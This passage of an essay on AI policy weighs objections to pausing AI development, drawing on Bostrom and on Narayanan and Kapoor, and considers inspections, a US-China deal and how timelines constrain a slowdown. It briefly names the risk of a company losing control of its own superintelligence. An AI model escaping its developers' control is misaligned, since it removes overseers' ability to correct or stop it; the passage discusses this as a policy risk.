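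Bostrom gives many reasons why a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Development could move to military projects or to countries that ignore the agreement. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends and society has had no practice with the systems in between. Enforcing a ban could require a powerful surveillance state. A temporary ban could also become permanent and deny everyone the benefits of AI.

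Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce strict limits. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, even though those weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The methods for building AI are widely known, and training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so limits would have to become stricter over time, perhaps including licences for new models and bans on open releases. They also object in principle to restricting companies that have harmed nobody in order to stop criminals who might misuse their products.

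Plan A answers some of these objections. Open research and inspections would make secret projects harder, slow progress would give society practice with each new generation of AI, and a deal that included China would give American companies less reason to fear falling behind. It is unknown whether the inspections would work. The objection about criminals is also weaker against the main danger in Plan A, that a company loses control of its own superintelligence, because that company would be directly responsible for the harm.

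Several of these dangers depend on the date. A pause in 2027 would probably look foolish if superintelligence were thirty years away, and its supporters would lose influence they might need later. If superintelligence were one year away, the greater danger would be failing to pause in time.

The date also limits the kind of slowdown governments can arrange. With ten years, they could negotiate a full treaty, develop ways to check compliance and test them on less important limits first. With one year, they might manage only a more modest agreement Bostrom describes, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI data centres are idle.
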